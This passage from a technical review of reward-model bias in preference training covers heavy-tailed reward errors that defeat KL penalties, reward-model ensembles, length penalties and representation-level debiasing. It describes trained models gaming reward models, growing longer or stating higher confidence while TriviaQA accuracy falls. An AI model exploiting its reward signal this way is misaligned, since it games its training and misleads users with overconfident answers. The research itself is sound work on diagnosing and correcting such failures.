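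Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual safeguard, a drift penalty of strength β, can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in a million answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000,000. If the trained model writes it once in 10,000 answers instead, its average reward rises by about 100, although its answers are no better. KL divergence, the standard measure of drift, rises by less than 0.001 because 9,999 answers out of 10,000 are the same as before.

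Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality. The errors of real reward models seem to have light tails but not to be independent of quality, so neither theorem describes them exactly. In practice, over-optimisation may come less from rare, enormous errors than from modest ones that are always in the same direction.

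### Combining reward models

Averaging several reward models removes only the errors they don't share. Suppose the variance of the error splits equally between a preference for length, a preference for confident wording, and random error, and that every reward model has the same two preferences. The table shows the average make-up of a wide margin, measured at 4.

| How the developer measures or selects pairs | Quality | Length | Confidence | Random error |
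|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of many reward models | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One reward model, equal lengths | 2.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of many, equal lengths | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each remedy increases the part of the margin that tracks what the user wants, which is a good reason to use it, but it also increases any bias that remains. The average difference in confidence is 50% larger with many reward models and responses of equal length than with one reward model and no length control.

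The results from Deng and colleagues are consistent with this. BeeS, which combines explicit and implicit margins, raised win rates in repeated rounds of DPO but hardly slowed the growth in length. After three rounds, the base model's answers averaged 2,565 characters with BeeS and 2,736 without it, and the instruction-tuned model's averaged 2,774 and 2,860. Both margins may have favoured longer answers, or longer answers may have been better.

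### Controlling length

A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward

reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

and set λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four training runs at each value.

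As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training with no penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

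Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that when one source of easy reward is removed, the model exploits another that is correlated with it. For instance, a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score unhedged answers higher. This explains the rise in confidence well, but it may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because a strong penalty could also teach the model to answer before it has reasoned enough.

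Over-optimisation comes from optimising a fixed reward too hard, whereas bias substitution comes from changing the reward and can appear under moderate training. Bias substitution is hard to detect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward. Their proof uses four reference models with the same reward model, correction and test data. After training, the first improves with no side effects, the second improves but gains another bias, the third replaces one bias with another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the correction went too far.

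A test set can't separate these cases because it doesn't contain the responses that each trained model writes. Separating them requires training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among sampled responses, and measuring the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness, for at least two reference models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included all the evidence needed to show that it worked.

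Correcting rewards for length across a whole dataset can still leave margins biased by length, because a margin compares two responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a method that makes this kind of correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them by more than their original bias.

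Fein and colleagues had more success by changing the reward model's internal representation of a response. They averaged this representation over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, and took the direction p from one average to the other. Before the reward model computes its score, they remove that direction from the representation h:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

When p is scaled to unit norm, the new representation has no component along the response-length direction. Across five reward models, the average absolute within-prompt correlation between reward and response length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 sampled answers, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five. On math problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

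The corrections also narrowed the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses on a standard benchmark, while ranking accuracy barely changed (70.1% before the length correction and 69.3% after). Part of the original margins may therefore have reflected surface features. But the narrower gap is only weak evidence of this, because removing any direction from the representation could shrink the rewards somewhat.

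The same method reduced the reward models' penalty for hedging, but it failed to correct their bias toward agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues made the models favor agreement with wrong users less, the models also favored agreement with right users less, or got worse in other ways. The models' representations apparently don't separate agreement from correctness along a single direction. For now, correcting length bias is therefore more realistic than correcting the bias toward agreement.

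A developer can check for these problems before using a reward model to select pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of 1,000 pairs, drawn from human votes, in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. If a reward model scores the other response much higher in many of these pairs, selecting pairs by its margin would probably favor length or formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses simple measures such as the number of characters and the number of paragraph breaks. A developer could compare these measures for the chosen and rejected responses in their own data, before and after selection, to see whether the filter has made one side consistently longer.

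### Pairs that differ in one respect

A developer can build pairs in which the responses differ only in something the user asked for, instead of correcting the reward model. SPaR does this by revising a failed response, and the checklist method selects pairs with a large gap on one requirement. In the heading experiment, when both responses had three headings, DPO left the number of headings almost unchanged (6.1, compared with 5.9 before training). This is direct evidence that matching responses on a feature can stop training from changing it much.

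In the same experiment, the pairs with three headings and two were deliberately alike in other ways, and the model still went to 81 headings. A pair that isolates one feature teaches the model whether to increase or decrease that feature, but not by how much. This is a problem for anything a user can have too much of, such as headings, detail, caution or brevity, but it is harmless for a requirement that a response either meets or fails, such as giving the year as 1876.

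One possible solution is to include pairs on both sides of the target. If a user wants three headings, the response with three would be chosen over one with two in some pairs and over one with four in others. A general preference for more headings would then raise the loss on the pairs with four, and a preference for fewer would raise it on the pairs with two. For the ice-rink prompt, a complete 300-word answer could be chosen over a 600-word version in one pair and over a version too short to include the location in another. The reward model might give both pairs narrow margins, so a developer would have to build them from the user's request rather than from the scores.
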